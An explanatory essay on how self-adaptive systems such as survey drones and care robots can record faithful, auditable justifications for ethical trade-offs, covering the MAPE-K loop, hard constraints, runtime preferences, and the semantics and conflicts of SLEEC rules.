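# Auditable justification of ethical trade-offs in self-adaptive systems

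## Self-adaptive systems and the ethical choices they make while running

A self-adaptive system is software, or a machine run by software, that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its behaviour while running. Researchers have applied the idea to sensor networks that alter their radio settings to save energy, underwater vehicles that keep their measurements accurate enough while using little power for sensing, and drones that hover or land when they become unstable.

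Most of these changes raise only technical questions, but some favour one value at the expense of another. If a drone surveys a nature reserve more often, for example, it collects better data about the birds, but it also disturbs more of them and films more of the people who live nearby. A self-adaptive system usually makes such a change without anyone approving it first. Auditable justification means that the system can afterwards give its reasons for the trade-off, with records that let an outsider check them.

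### The MAPE-K loop

The field grew out of concern that software was becoming too complex for people to look after. IBM gave this warning in a manifesto in October 2001, citing installations with tens of millions of lines of code that skilled staff had to configure, tune and repair by hand. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) described the company's proposed remedy, computing systems that manage themselves once an administrator has given them high-level objectives. The basic unit of such a system pairs an ordinary resource, such as a printer or a database, with a manager program that watches and adjusts it.

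The current definition keeps that split. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, adopts two principles from the software engineer Danny Weyns. Externally, a self-adaptive system reaches its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human help. Internally, it consists of a managed system, which does the job users care about, and a managing system, which controls how well that job is done. In a sensor network, the managed system collects the data, and the managing system minimizes the energy this uses.

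The standard design for the managing system is the MAPE-K loop, short for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, walk through it with a drone that is running out of power:

1. Monitor: the managing system reads the state of the drone and its environment, including the battery level.
2. Analyse: it works out whether the drone's behaviour has to change. Here the remaining energy is too low, and carrying on could end in a crash.
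3. Plan: it produces a new course of action, which is to abandon the mission and land safely.
4. Execute: it carries the plan out on the drone.

All four functions read from and write to the knowledge store, and they communicate with one another through it.

A flat battery leaves a system with few options, but the planning step usually has to choose between several workable ones. Some of the planners that Mahdavi Hezavehi reviews add up a weighted score, for instance of response time and cost. Others set thresholds, such as a maximum packet loss, and then minimise energy use among the options that meet them. Nearly all of them consider the expected benefit of an adaptation, and a smaller number also consider its cost, but the risk to people's safety or privacy or to the environment has been "largely ignored so far". Methods for choosing between options at runtime are old and widely used in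 industry, but applying them to options that differ in how they affect people and animals is much newer.

### Hard and soft ethics

A self-adaptive system must obey the law, but legal compliance and good performance are not enough to settle its ethical choices. Luciano Floridi's *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018) explains why by comparing regulation to the rules of a game, which separate legal moves from illegal ones but do not help a player find the good moves among the legal ones. Ethical guidance beyond the law matters most where regulations give no clear answer, where competing interests need balancing, and where an organisation could do more than the law requires.

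Floridi calls the reasoning that fills this gap soft ethics. It concerns what one ought to do beyond existing regulation, without breaking the rules or trying to change them. He uses hard ethics to mean the moral reasoning that makes, shapes or challenges the law. His example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat although the law required her to. He says the two are easier to separate in theory than in practice.

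Engineers who adopted Floridi's terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" changed the meaning of the first. *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) uses "hard ethics" for norms rooted in legal frameworks and established social convention, with a hospital triage robot as its example. The 2026 research agenda discussed below uses it for the non-negotiable constraints that come from law, regulation and safety. The new meaning suits machines, since nobody wants a drone to break airspace rules on moral grounds. But it omits the moral conditions Floridi sets: he thinks soft ethics is only appropriate where the law is already on the right side morally, and he limits it by human rights as well as legal compliance. A drone that fully complied with a bad surveillance law would therefore satisfy the engineers' version of hard ethics without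 meeting Floridi's conditions.

The engineers mean a requirement of law, regulation or safety that the system may not trade away, and "hard constraint" is a less ambiguous name for it. An option that breaks no hard constraint is admissible. Soft ethics covers the choice among admissible options, where a system needs reasons for its choice beyond the option being allowed.

### Ethical preferences as runtime requirements

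Most existing methods settle soft ethics before deployment. Designers build in a fixed policy, a ranking of priorities or a single ethical theory, and the running system applies it. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that this practice assumes people's ethical expectations are stable, foreseeable and much the same from person to person. In their view, none of these assumptions holds for systems that work among many people over a long time.

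They propose treating ethical preferences as runtime requirements. In software engineering, a requirement states what a system must achieve, and developers normally settle it before they build. A runtime requirement is one that the system stores, monitors and revises during operation. In the loop, the knowledge store would hold the current preferences, monitoring would detect signs that they had changed, and planning would use the latest version.

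Their main reason is what they call ethical uncertainty, which they trace to three sources. First, designers can observe little of what the people affected will expect. Second, what those people find acceptable depends on circumstances. They may accept a flight over a reserve in winter but not in the nesting season, and judge a flight beside houses differently again. Third, people hold different views and may interpret the same principle differently.

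The last source takes the problem beyond ordinary engineering. Self-adaptive systems already cope with noisy sensors and changing workloads, where better information generally makes the decision easier. But if a system is required to keep disturbance to wildlife acceptable, even a perfect count of startled birds would not settle what "acceptable" means, and a conservation agency and a farmer could each defend a different answer. Autili and colleagues write that, in general, even an explicitly stated ethical requirement may have no single correct interpretation.

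If designers cannot specify the ethical behaviour itself, they can still specify how the system should arrive at it, leaving some details to be settled while it runs. The paper's term for such specifications is "ethical meta-requirements". They define how the system acquires and represents preferences, updates them from feedback, detects conflicts among them and keeps every decision within the hard constraints.

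Conflicts will follow, sometimes between groups and sometimes within one person who wants both good data and privacy. Some will stay hidden until circumstances change, as when a village festival begins under the flight path. The system would have to resolve conflicts as they arise, possibly through negotiation among stakeholders. The paper therefore calls for conflict management to be auditable, a requirement that gives auditable justification its present form: the system must be able to justify why it selected a particular trade-off, given the ethical evidence it had and the constraints that applied. This requirement matters more here than for a conventional system, whose fixed priorities an auditor can read in the design documents, because those documents cannot establish which priorities were in force at a given time if priorities change during operation.

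The paper sets out challenges and research questions but "does not propose a concrete solution" for meeting this demand. It contains no algorithm, prototype or experiment; simulations, case studies and user studies are planned for later work. The architecture of Boltz and colleagues is also a vision. In it, one software intermediary represents each person's preferences, another checks the law and looks for compromises, and an outside auditor monitors both.

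*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that enforces written social, legal and ethical rules while a system runs, and *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a method for tracing adaptation decisions back to stakeholders' values. These are some of the parts needed for a system that revises its ethical priorities in the field and then justifies the result to an auditor, but neither is such a system.

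### The case for fixing priorities beforehand

Many researchers would rather not build such a system. They want people to debate and set the priorities in advance, and the machine to apply them without discretion.

The best reason for this is predictability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the argument in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and it applies to self-adaptive systems even though they were not writing about them. Judges are bound by precedent so that people can foresee how courts will treat them, and can sign contracts and plan their lives accordingly. An engineer may find it perverse to follow an old decision when a better one is available, but an algorithm that takes over a social function should be just as predictable to the people it governs. Residents near a reserve may care more about knowing when the camera will be on than about whether each flight strikes the ideal balance.

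Fixed priorities are also easier to check. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes work in which a robot ranked its possible actions by Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, used only as a test case. A model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of a system, checked every way two or three candidate actions could compare under the laws. It confirmed that the robot broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. Nobody can run such a proof in advance on a ranking that does not exist yet. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) argues that such verification matters because, if a community holds a value dear enough to call it moral, a system that could seriously damage that value should meet the same verification standards as safety-critical systems.

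The approach is still in active development. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (October 2026) published a small reasoning program that compares actions using a declared table of priorities, such as 100 for protection of life and 40 for privacy. Anyone can inspect the table, an institution that disagrees can change it, and the program reports a tie when the table does not rank one action above the other. *Formal Raising* states that its guarantees are relative to the chosen table and to the model of the world behind it.

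People can misjudge a table of values they wrote themselves. Dennis and Fisher built a smart-home controller that was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The developers had given "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because light consumes electricity. People could not leave in the dark, so turning on the lights was a means to their safety. Since "lights on" counted as slightly bad, the principle ruled out turning them on, and the controller did not evacuate anyone. Each value looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many stakeholders would have approved the model.

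The smart home example shows that a fixed ranking can still be unpredictable. It is weaker evidence for setting ethical priorities at runtime, because the natural remedy is to test the fixed rules against scenarios such as "there is a fire", as Dennis and Fisher recommend. A system that rewrote its own priorities could contain the same kind of hidden mistake and would be harder to test. Anyone who learned to feed it false preferences could also manipulate it, a danger that Autili and colleagues list among their open questions.

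Much of the disagreement depends on how far designers can foresee the changes that matter. A rule can mention the season, so the nesting season alone doesn't justify runtime preferences. An unforeseen incident that changes what a village will tolerate is a better argument for them. Dennis and Fisher concede that it is becoming harder to determine the ethics of each possible action at design time as systems enter more dynamic and uncertain settings. The positions also overlap, since Autili and colleagues want to keep regulation and design-time analysis, and their meta-requirements are fixed before deployment. Residents could then know in advance how the drone's priorities may change, though not what they will be next spring, and no one has tested whether that is predictable enough.

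### A drone with five plans

Autili and colleagues use an environmental monitoring drone as the running example in their agenda. The drone adjusts its flight path, sensors and data collection while balancing accuracy, battery use, disturbance to wildlife, the privacy of nearby communities and regulation. Aviation safety and airspace rules are hard constraints, while the balance between data quality, privacy and ecological impact belongs to soft ethics.

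The paper gives no numbers for its drone example, so every figure in the version below is invented. The drone is surveying an area with nesting birds and residents nearby, and its planning step has produced five candidate plans. Each plan is scored on three measures, and lower is better for all three.

| Plan | Area missed (%) | Expected nest disturbances | Identifiable footage of residents (minutes) |
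|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 (uncertain: between 3 and 9) | 10 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 2 |

In this example, the height limit of 120 metres is a hard constraint. Plan E violates it by flying at 150 metres, while the other four plans stay within it.

Plan A surveys 16 percentage points more of the area than plan B, but it brings five more expected nest disturbances and eight more minutes of footage in which someone could recognise a resident. The table doesn't show how to weigh coverage, nest disturbances and identifiable footage against each other. A flat ban on filming residents, the yes-or-no kind of rule Drechsler and Plump use, would not separate the plans either, because all five film someone. Plan A's disturbance figure also ranges from 3, which is lower than plan C's, to 9, which is more than twice plan C's. The drone has to commit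 to a plan before anyone knows which figure is right.

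## What a justification is and how it differs from an explanation

Suppose the drone flies plan B and a resident asks why. She may want an explanation, which describes what caused the decision: the readings the planner received and what it computed from them. Or she may want a justification, which gives the reasons for the decision, including why plan B was preferable to the alternatives. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, treats building agents that explain their decisions or follow social norms as more basic problems, and poses "justified agency" as a new challenge for AI researchers.

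### Motivating and normative reasons

The distinction between justification and explanation rests on the one philosophers draw between normative and motivating reasons for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines normative reasons as those that favour or justify an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. It defines motivating reasons as those that the agent takes to favour the action and that guide her in acting.

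*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out and his belief that donating would tell him explain why he donated. They don't justify his donation, because he knew that his doctor could run a test without putting anyone else at risk.

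If John later said that he had given blood to help accident victims, he would be citing a good reason that had not moved him. That is a rationalisation: a justification whose stated reasons played no part in the decision. A justification is faithful when its stated reasons are the ones that determined the decision. Some justifications fall in between, for instance by citing a minor reason and leaving out the main one. (Philosophers who follow Donald Davidson use "rationalization" for any account of an agent's actual reasons, which is nearly the opposite, and several of the papers below follow him.)

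The line between explanation and justification is open to dispute. *Explaining Reasons* analyses normative reasons as explanations of why acting would be good in some way, which would make a justification a kind of explanation. Even so, why plan B was good is a separate question from why the drone flew it, because the drone could fly a good plan for reasons unrelated to the plan's merits.

### The argument that justification is enough

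Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust an algorithm that nobody can explain, so long as it is justifiable. By "justifiable" they mean that there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many models are too complex for anyone to state their motivating reasons. A simpler, readable model would avoid the problem, but for images, genetic data or health records developers often cannot find one that performs as well.
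2. Tools that claim to explain such models afterwards do not recover those reasons. LIME, one of the leading tools, fits a simple linear model around a single decision, such as the refusal of Steve's loan, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so another applicant would get different coefficients from the same black box.
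3. Trust does not require understanding. People trust paracetamol although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Nor does understanding guarantee trust: if a transparent rule for allocating organs cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, people would trust it less once they understood it.
4. The moral question about a decision is whether good normative reasons support it. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not investigate what really moved her.
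5. People can supply normative reasons without opening the model. If the model places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, they can compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of life with those of other patients.
6. A model that is reliable and justifiable can therefore be trusted even if nobody can explain it.

The word "reliable" comes from the paper's introduction. The abstract omits it and presents justifiability as sufficient by itself, which the argument does not support. People trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, so the example is about evidence of reliability and has little to do with moral argument.

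The fifth step is the weakest. Babic and colleagues suggest that society may want to keep race out of organ allocation whatever the consequences, but nobody can confirm from a finished queue that race played no part in it. They also imagine a queue that puts fifty older white patients in poor health ahead of fifty younger black patients in good health. They find this queue hard to justify but allow that it might be justifiable if a coin toss had produced it. In both examples the justification depends on how the decision was made, so at least part of an explanation has to come first. That part need not describe individual neurons, and Babic and colleagues are right that a full mechanical account would not help much with the moral question.

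### Whether the stated reasons did the work

An auditor must judge both whether yesterday's flight was acceptable and whether the drone should keep flying. To make the second judgment, she needs some idea of what the drone will do next, and the stated reasons can help her predict that only if they influenced its last decision.

Baum, Köhl and Schmidt, in *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them*, use a program that has only ever received lists of numbers in descending order to illustrate the difficulty. Given 5, 3, 0, it returned 0, 3, 5. Its goal may be to sort lists or only to reverse them, and both accounts fit everything it has done. Given a list such as 3, 5, 0, however, a sorting program would return 0, 3, 5, while a reversing program would return 0, 5, 3.

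In the same paper, Baum and colleagues borrow Kant's example of a merchant who is honest only because he worries about his reputation. His customers can rely on him, but he isn't trustworthy, because he is honest for the wrong reason. They conclude that a trustworthy system must act for permissible reasons and report those reasons accurately.

Babic and colleagues reply that we ask about people's motives to decide whether to trust them in future, and that we have carried this habit over to machines, which have no readily discernible motives and are only useful or not useful. This is partly right, since a long record of good results can support a prediction without any account of reasons, as it does for paracetamol. But such a record is a good guide only while conditions stay similar, and engineers build self-adaptive systems for conditions that change. A drone may have disturbed no nests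 all winter because it avoided them or because there were none, so its winter record is a poor guide to what it will do in spring.

Their comparison with appeal courts also has an exception, since they accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge however good the written opinion was. They call such exceptions extreme, but part of an auditor's job is to look for them. People affected by a decision also need to know something about how it was made. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need to know both how the model processes its inputs and what purpose the system serves to decide whether and how to contest a decision.

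Justifiability can therefore replace explainability for some single decisions, where only the outcome matters, but not for a system that will keep making decisions under new conditions. Such a system's justifications must be faithful to how it actually makes decisions, and testing for that is a separate problem.

### Systems that choose by their reasons

One way to get faithful justifications is to build a system that chooses by weighing reasons and records how it weighed them. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) sketches this for a hospital robot that must either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. The request might be for a glass of water or for resuscitation, and the robot does not know how urgent it is.

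For each possible meaning of the request, every moral principle that applies produces an argument for the options it permits. The strength of the argument is the probability of that meaning multiplied by the importance of the principle. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the arguments and the option's expected usefulness for its ordinary task, then chooses the option with the highest total. In the paper's example, an option with moral support of 18 and usefulness of 3 beats an option that scores 10 on both, by 21 to 20.

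The robot stores the whole network of arguments, and anyone with the same information can repeat the calculation. However, the design gives no firm guarantees. If an emergency is improbable enough, other considerations can outweigh it, and the robot may not attempt the rescue. Baum and colleagues accept that dangerous applications need constraints that override everything else. They also leave open how to turn the stored network into an explanation that people can use.

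*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weights with ranked rules. Its simulated agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. A person on the bridge is a reason to wait, a person drowning is a reason to attempt a rescue, and the rescue takes priority when the agent cannot do both. The agent may then take only actions that fit the obligation with priority. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" (a human or a program) names the obligation the agent violated and the reason for that obligation. The agent adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the ones it followed.

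Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first implementation and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, with a rule-based program as the judge. For the agent's actions to be morally justifiable, Dargasz requires that it have a comprehensive set of reasons with plausible priorities and that those reasons strictly bind its behaviour. The design is meant to guarantee the binding, but the quality of the reasons depends on who taught them to the agent. The binding also makes the agent more predictable, because once it has learned its priorities, the same morally relevant facts always lead to the same obligations.

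### Four difficult cases

Variations on the drone example show how explanation and justification can come apart.

A sensor fault can lead a drone to a good choice. Suppose the planner ignores birds and picks the widest coverage that the battery allows. A stuck gauge reads low, so plans A and C appear to be out of range and the drone flies plan B. It is nesting season, and B is in fact the best choice. The fault explains why the drone flew B, but it was nobody's reason for flying B. Baum and colleagues (2024) call an action justifiable if the normative reasons in fact favour it, and justified if the reasons the agent has favour it. Flying B was justifiable, but the drone was not justified in flying it. Once a technician repairs the gauge, the drone will fly plan A over the nests.

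The drone flies plan A past a hamlet, and its record correctly shows that the planner gave little weight to filming the residents because they rarely complain. The record is a good explanation but a poor justification, because people who rarely complain may still mind being filmed. Even so, Baum and colleagues point out in their paper on trustworthiness that engineers can use an accurate account of a bad reason to improve the system, and that it should damage trust less than a cover story would.

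*A sound reason invented afterwards.* The planner takes whichever admissible plan it finishes computing first, which happens to be B. A separate program then writes that B protected nesting birds. The reason is sound, and someone reviewing only that flight might not object to it, but it is a rationalisation because it played no part in the choice. If the planner finishes plan A first next week, the program will cite A's coverage instead. A justification written a month later can still be faithful if it is drawn from stored working. Baum, Hermanns and Speith acknowledge that, for black-box systems, a network of arguments reconstructed in hindsight may not reflect the true reasoning, and they leave the problem to future research.

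Suppose a sixth plan has the same scores as B and differs only in flying the route clockwise. There are reasons to prefer either of these plans to the others, but none to prefer one of the two to the other. If the system picks between them at random, the explanation of its choice ends with the random draw. We can justify using a draw to choose between equally good plans, but not the choice of one over the other.

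The hospital robot picks at random in such cases. The bridge agent also picks at random, but only when two obligations conflict and it has not yet learned which has priority, so it may wait at the bridge while someone drowns. Its ranking is incomplete, and the two actions are not equally good. A record that showed only "random choice" would not distinguish the two cases, and claiming that the bridge agent's options were equal would be a rationalisation.

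### Whether a machine can have reasons

Some philosophers would object to the idea that a drone can have reasons. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, define practical reason as a human capacity for deciding what to do through reflection. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, reports the view that an agent's reasons for action are part of its psychology. If that view is right, a planner with no psychology has no reasons for action.

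The objection does not affect normative reasons if those reasons are facts, which Dargasz describes as the usual view. The fact that plan A is likely to disturb more nests counts against it whether a person or a machine is choosing.

Motivating reasons are harder to attribute to artificial agents, which Dargasz concedes have no genuine motives in the human sense. The 2017 paper on trustworthiness uses a less demanding definition, in which a system's reasons are its goals and the information it used in pursuing them. This is enough for an audit, because an auditor can test whether a piece of information made a difference. For example, she can change the predicted number of disturbed nests, leave everything else alone, and see whether the planner still picks B. This test does not require the drone to have a mind, though a single test can mislead, since the footage figures alone might have been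 enough to favour B.

The designers' reasons are necessary because someone has to defend the choice of a rule that puts nests first in the breeding season. Babic and colleagues doubt that people should hand this kind of moral reasoning to machines, because the facts a machine collects cannot determine which principle to adopt.

But the designers' reasons for the rule do not show that the drone applied it properly to plans the designers never saw. The smart-home controller described earlier failed in a fire even though its developers had a sensible reason for each value. If priorities also change at runtime, as Autili and colleagues propose, the designers may have reasons only for the procedure that produced the current priorities, not for the priorities themselves. A justification then needs both the designers' reasons for the procedure and the system's record of how it reached the decision.

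Someone also has to answer for the result. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that a component can cause a failure without being morally responsible for it, and that sometimes nobody could have foreseen the harm. They want a person to make many such decisions, after receiving the system's recommendation and the reasons for it. When a drone replans in mid-air, no person makes the decision. Its operator gets the reasons after the flight, when she can correct the system but can no longer prevent what it did.

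### The four parts of a trade-off justification

A trade-off justification has to answer a contrastive question, such as "why plan B rather than plan A?", and the answer depends on the rival plan. Saying that plan B was expected to disturb only one nest isn't enough, because another plan might have disturbed none.

Plan B was preferable to plan E because E would have broken the 120-metre height limit. Without that fact, choosing B looks like a mistake, because E matches B on disturbance and footage and misses only 6% of the area, while B misses 20%. Justifying the choice of B over plan D requires only the evidence, because D does worse on all three measures.

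Justifying B over plans A and C, which cover more ground, also requires a rule. Suppose that in the nesting season the drone must fly the admissible plan with the fewest expected nest disturbances. This rule selects B, which has 1 expected disturbance, compared with 4 for C and 6 for A. It would still select B if A's true figure were 3, the bottom of its range.

A full answer to "why B rather than A?" therefore has four parts:

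- The constraints that applied: the height limit ruled out plan E and left A, B, C and D.
- The evidence: B was expected to cause 1 nest disturbance and 2 minutes of identifiable footage, against 6 disturbances (between 3 and 9) and 10 minutes for A.
- The ranking or rule that settled the choice: in the nesting season, the fewest expected disturbances.
- The loss accepted: B left 20% of the area unsurveyed, 16 percentage points more than A.

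The planner has no further use for the loss once it has chosen, so software could easily leave it out of the entry. But better coverage still mattered, even though the birds came first. If a rare species is later found nesting in the area the drone missed, the entry shows that the system had counted the gap in coverage against plan B.

The two designs described above would record the loss differently. The hospital robot's totals show that, in the example, it gave up 7 points of usefulness to gain 8 points of moral support. The bridge agent's rules contain no quantities, so its record could identify the obligation that lost, which was to wait, but not how likely the rescue was to push someone into the water.

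The four parts show that plan B follows from the rule and the evidence, but not that the rule is right. A farmer who wanted the whole area surveyed could accept every entry and still object to putting nests first, and whoever set that priority would have to answer him.

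## How constraints rule options out

Constraints come first among the four parts because they determine which plans the selection rule compares. In the drone example, the 120-metre height limit ruled out plan E, which flies at 150 metres and would otherwise have ranked above plan B.

### The argument against plan E

To justify leaving plan E out, the drone's operator has to establish three premises:

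1. The height limit was in force when the drone chose.
2. The conditions under which the limit applies held.
3. Plan E would have broken it.

If all three premises are true, E is ruled out however good it is, because nobody may trade a hard constraint for extra coverage. To fault the drone for excluding E, a critic has to deny at least one of the premises. A critic can also object to the limit itself, but that is a dispute with the aviation authority.

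An auditor should check whether the altitude limit was in force, because rules change and authorities grant exemptions. If the operator had a permit for higher survey flights but nobody loaded it into the system, the drone lost coverage unnecessarily by following a limit that did not apply.

An auditor needs to know whether the constraint's conditions held. If the limit applies only outside a zone set aside for survey flights, the answer depends on the drone's estimated position, and a small error near the boundary could make that answer wrong.

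Whether E would have broken the limit depends on how height is measured. If the plan gives height above a take-off point at the foot of a hill, but the legal limit applies to height above the ground directly below, a drone 150 metres above take-off might be only 100 metres above the slope it is surveying. A critic could also ask whether the planner tried E's route at 120 metres, since ruling out E does not rule out every similar plan. The lower flight might startle more birds, but the planner would have to score that plan to establish this.

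The stored record of this decision should also state what the system gave up to comply. Here it gave up 14 percentage points of coverage, with no difference in expected disturbance or footage. This loss is mostly the same unsurveyed ground as the 16 points that plan B gives up against plan A, so adding the two figures would count most of that ground twice.

A regulator or operator who sees 14 points lost on flight after flight has a reason to review the limit or apply for an exemption. The figure also shows whether the constraint affected the choice. If E had been worse than B on every measure, the drone would have flown B even without the height limit, and citing the limit would add nothing to the justification. The software can compute the loss after the choice and leave it out of the selection rule, so that the planner does not weigh the limit against the points lost.

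### Rules with exceptions

A height limit is a simple constraint, but many of the norms that a robot has to follow have exceptions. One notation for these norms is the SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced a method for writing these rules. Ethicists, lawyers and engineers start from principles such as privacy, look at what a particular robot can do, draft a rule, and revise it until they find no more conflicts.

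A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response, and "unless" clauses that override the response when another condition holds. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a care robot that opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

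Such a rule excludes options by requiring something incompatible with them. Outright bans are harder to express in the notation. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) defines a language in which a ban must have a time limit, so that it cannot disable a function permanently. One of its sample rules forbids a drone from flying home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. The 120-metre limit would have to be rewritten as a response to an event, such as "when the drone reaches 115 metres, then level off".

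The SLEEC notation does not distinguish legal rules from other rules either. One published rule set for a care robot contains a rule about sharing medical data and another about greeting patients in their own language. SLEEC rules therefore include both hard constraints and soft-ethics choices made before deployment.

### One drone rule, two readings

SLEEC@run.time is a process for enforcing these rules while a system operates. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, illustrate it with a rule for a firefighting drone, which they take from Getir Yaman's group:

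- When the camera starts, sound the alarm,
- unless a person is nearby, in which case go home,
- unless the temperature is above 35 °C.

The last clause has no "in which case", so the drone doesn't have to respond when that clause applies. In the executable version of the rule, the drone sounds the alarm if nobody is nearby. If someone is nearby and the temperature is 35 degrees or less, it goes home. If someone is nearby and the temperature is above 35 degrees, the rule requires nothing.

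The paper also describes the rule's logic in prose: the last clause takes priority over the others, and a clause wins when its condition is "the last condition that evaluates to true". A reader could take this to mean that heat cancels the response whether or not anyone is there. With the camera just started, the two readings compare like this:

| Person nearby | Above 35 °C | Executable version | Last true condition wins |
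|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| No | Yes | Sound the alarm | Nothing required |

They differ only when the scene is hot and empty. De Sanctis and colleagues do not discuss that combination, because the earlier exception holds in both cases they work through.

Their program follows Troquard and colleagues, who treat each "unless" as an exception to the exception before it, so that it counts only if the earlier one holds. A footnote in the same paper mentions another way of placing the brackets, and on that bracketing heat alone would silence the alarm. The curtain example can't tell the two apart, because the response for a distressed user is the same as the default. (*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) makes a separate complaint, that formalising "unless" as an inclusive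 "or" introduces logical inconsistencies.)

The program does not implement what seems to be the intended reading of the drone rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that above 35 degrees there is probably a fire nearby, which outweighs concerns about filming a bystander. No response is therefore required, and the drone may use its camera without restrictions.

The nested reading is deliberate in other rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, a longer paper by the De Sanctis group, describes a care robot that leads exercise sessions. When the patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already done that, it asks how they are. If they have physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. Under the nested reading, a patient who finishes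 every repetition but is in pain gets the next exercise. The paper defends the order as a way to avoid needless interruptions, and leaves severe problems to the robot's ordinary control software.

An auditor therefore cannot tell from a rule's wording how the system interprets it. If the firefighting drone sounds its alarm in an empty, burning yard, an entry reading "camera rule applied, alarm sounded" could describe either correct behaviour or a fault. The record has to identify the version of the rule and its semantics, which define what each combination of conditions requires. The version is especially important because SLEEC@run.time lets people upload revised rules to a running system.

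The record should also show what each condition was based on. "Person nearby" means the drone's vision software detected someone, but the software can miss people. "Above 35 degrees" is a proxy for fire, so on a 38-degree summer afternoon with no fire, the rule would let the drone film a bystander without any response.

### Enforcement around the MAPE-K loop

SLEEC@run.time leaves the drone's own control software in place and wraps a second MAPE-K loop around it. A monitor reads the drone's sensors through its existing interfaces and turns the readings into the conditions used in the rules. The knowledge store holds the rules as an executable formal model. An enforcer, which handles both analysis and planning, runs this model to determine the drone's obligations. An executor turns those obligations into tasks and sends them to the drone.

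In the longer paper's version, these tasks override the robot's existing plan once the robot reaches a stable state in which it can safely switch to them. The enforcer does not handle the robot's other adaptations, such as optimisation and replanning.

This enforcer could interrupt plan B, but it would not choose B over A. It also acts when a condition becomes true. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* allows a system to spend a while in an "ethics-critical" state as long as corrective actions can bring it back. That suits a robot that has to close a door for a patient's privacy, but it is a poor fit for a height limit, because a drone that climbs to 150 metres and then descends has already broken the rule. The planner therefore has to discard plan E before the system executes it.

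The 2026 paper on the firefighting drone reports no experiments. The longer paper reports experiments on the care robot, using 750 test cases with random conditions and simulated perception. The obligations the software produced matched the expected ones in all 750 cases. Enforcement added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most.

The paper concludes that the approach is effective at enforcing ethical principles, which is more than the test supports. The expected answers came from the same semantics as the software, so a misreading of "unless" in that semantics would not have lowered the score of 750 out of 750. The test shows only that the program runs the rules as formalised. The evidence for the quality of the rules comes from interviews with four computing academics who had all published on SLEEC. They found the rules generally clear and correct, and suggested changes that the authors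 adopted. No patients or nurses took part in the interviews.

### Rules that collide

Two reasonable rules can be impossible to obey together. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a vacuous conflict, triggering one rule always leads to violating another. In a situational conflict, the rules clash only in some circumstances.

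They illustrate the situational kind with a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver if the patient asks to stop monitoring while the health risk is high. Another forbids the notification if the patient asks for privacy and has not consented to the alert. If a high-risk patient makes both requests without having consented, the system cannot obey both rules. Avoiding harm is a reason to send the alert, but autonomy and privacy are reasons not to.

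A checking tool can find such a clash before it affects any patient. Silva Junior and colleagues ran one called LEGOS-SLEEC, which diagnosed a different conflict over consent. In this case, a patient switches to partial tracking while the system is tracking them outdoors. The new consent setting forbids the system from continuing, but another rule requires the tracking within 300 seconds of the start command, so the controller gets stuck.

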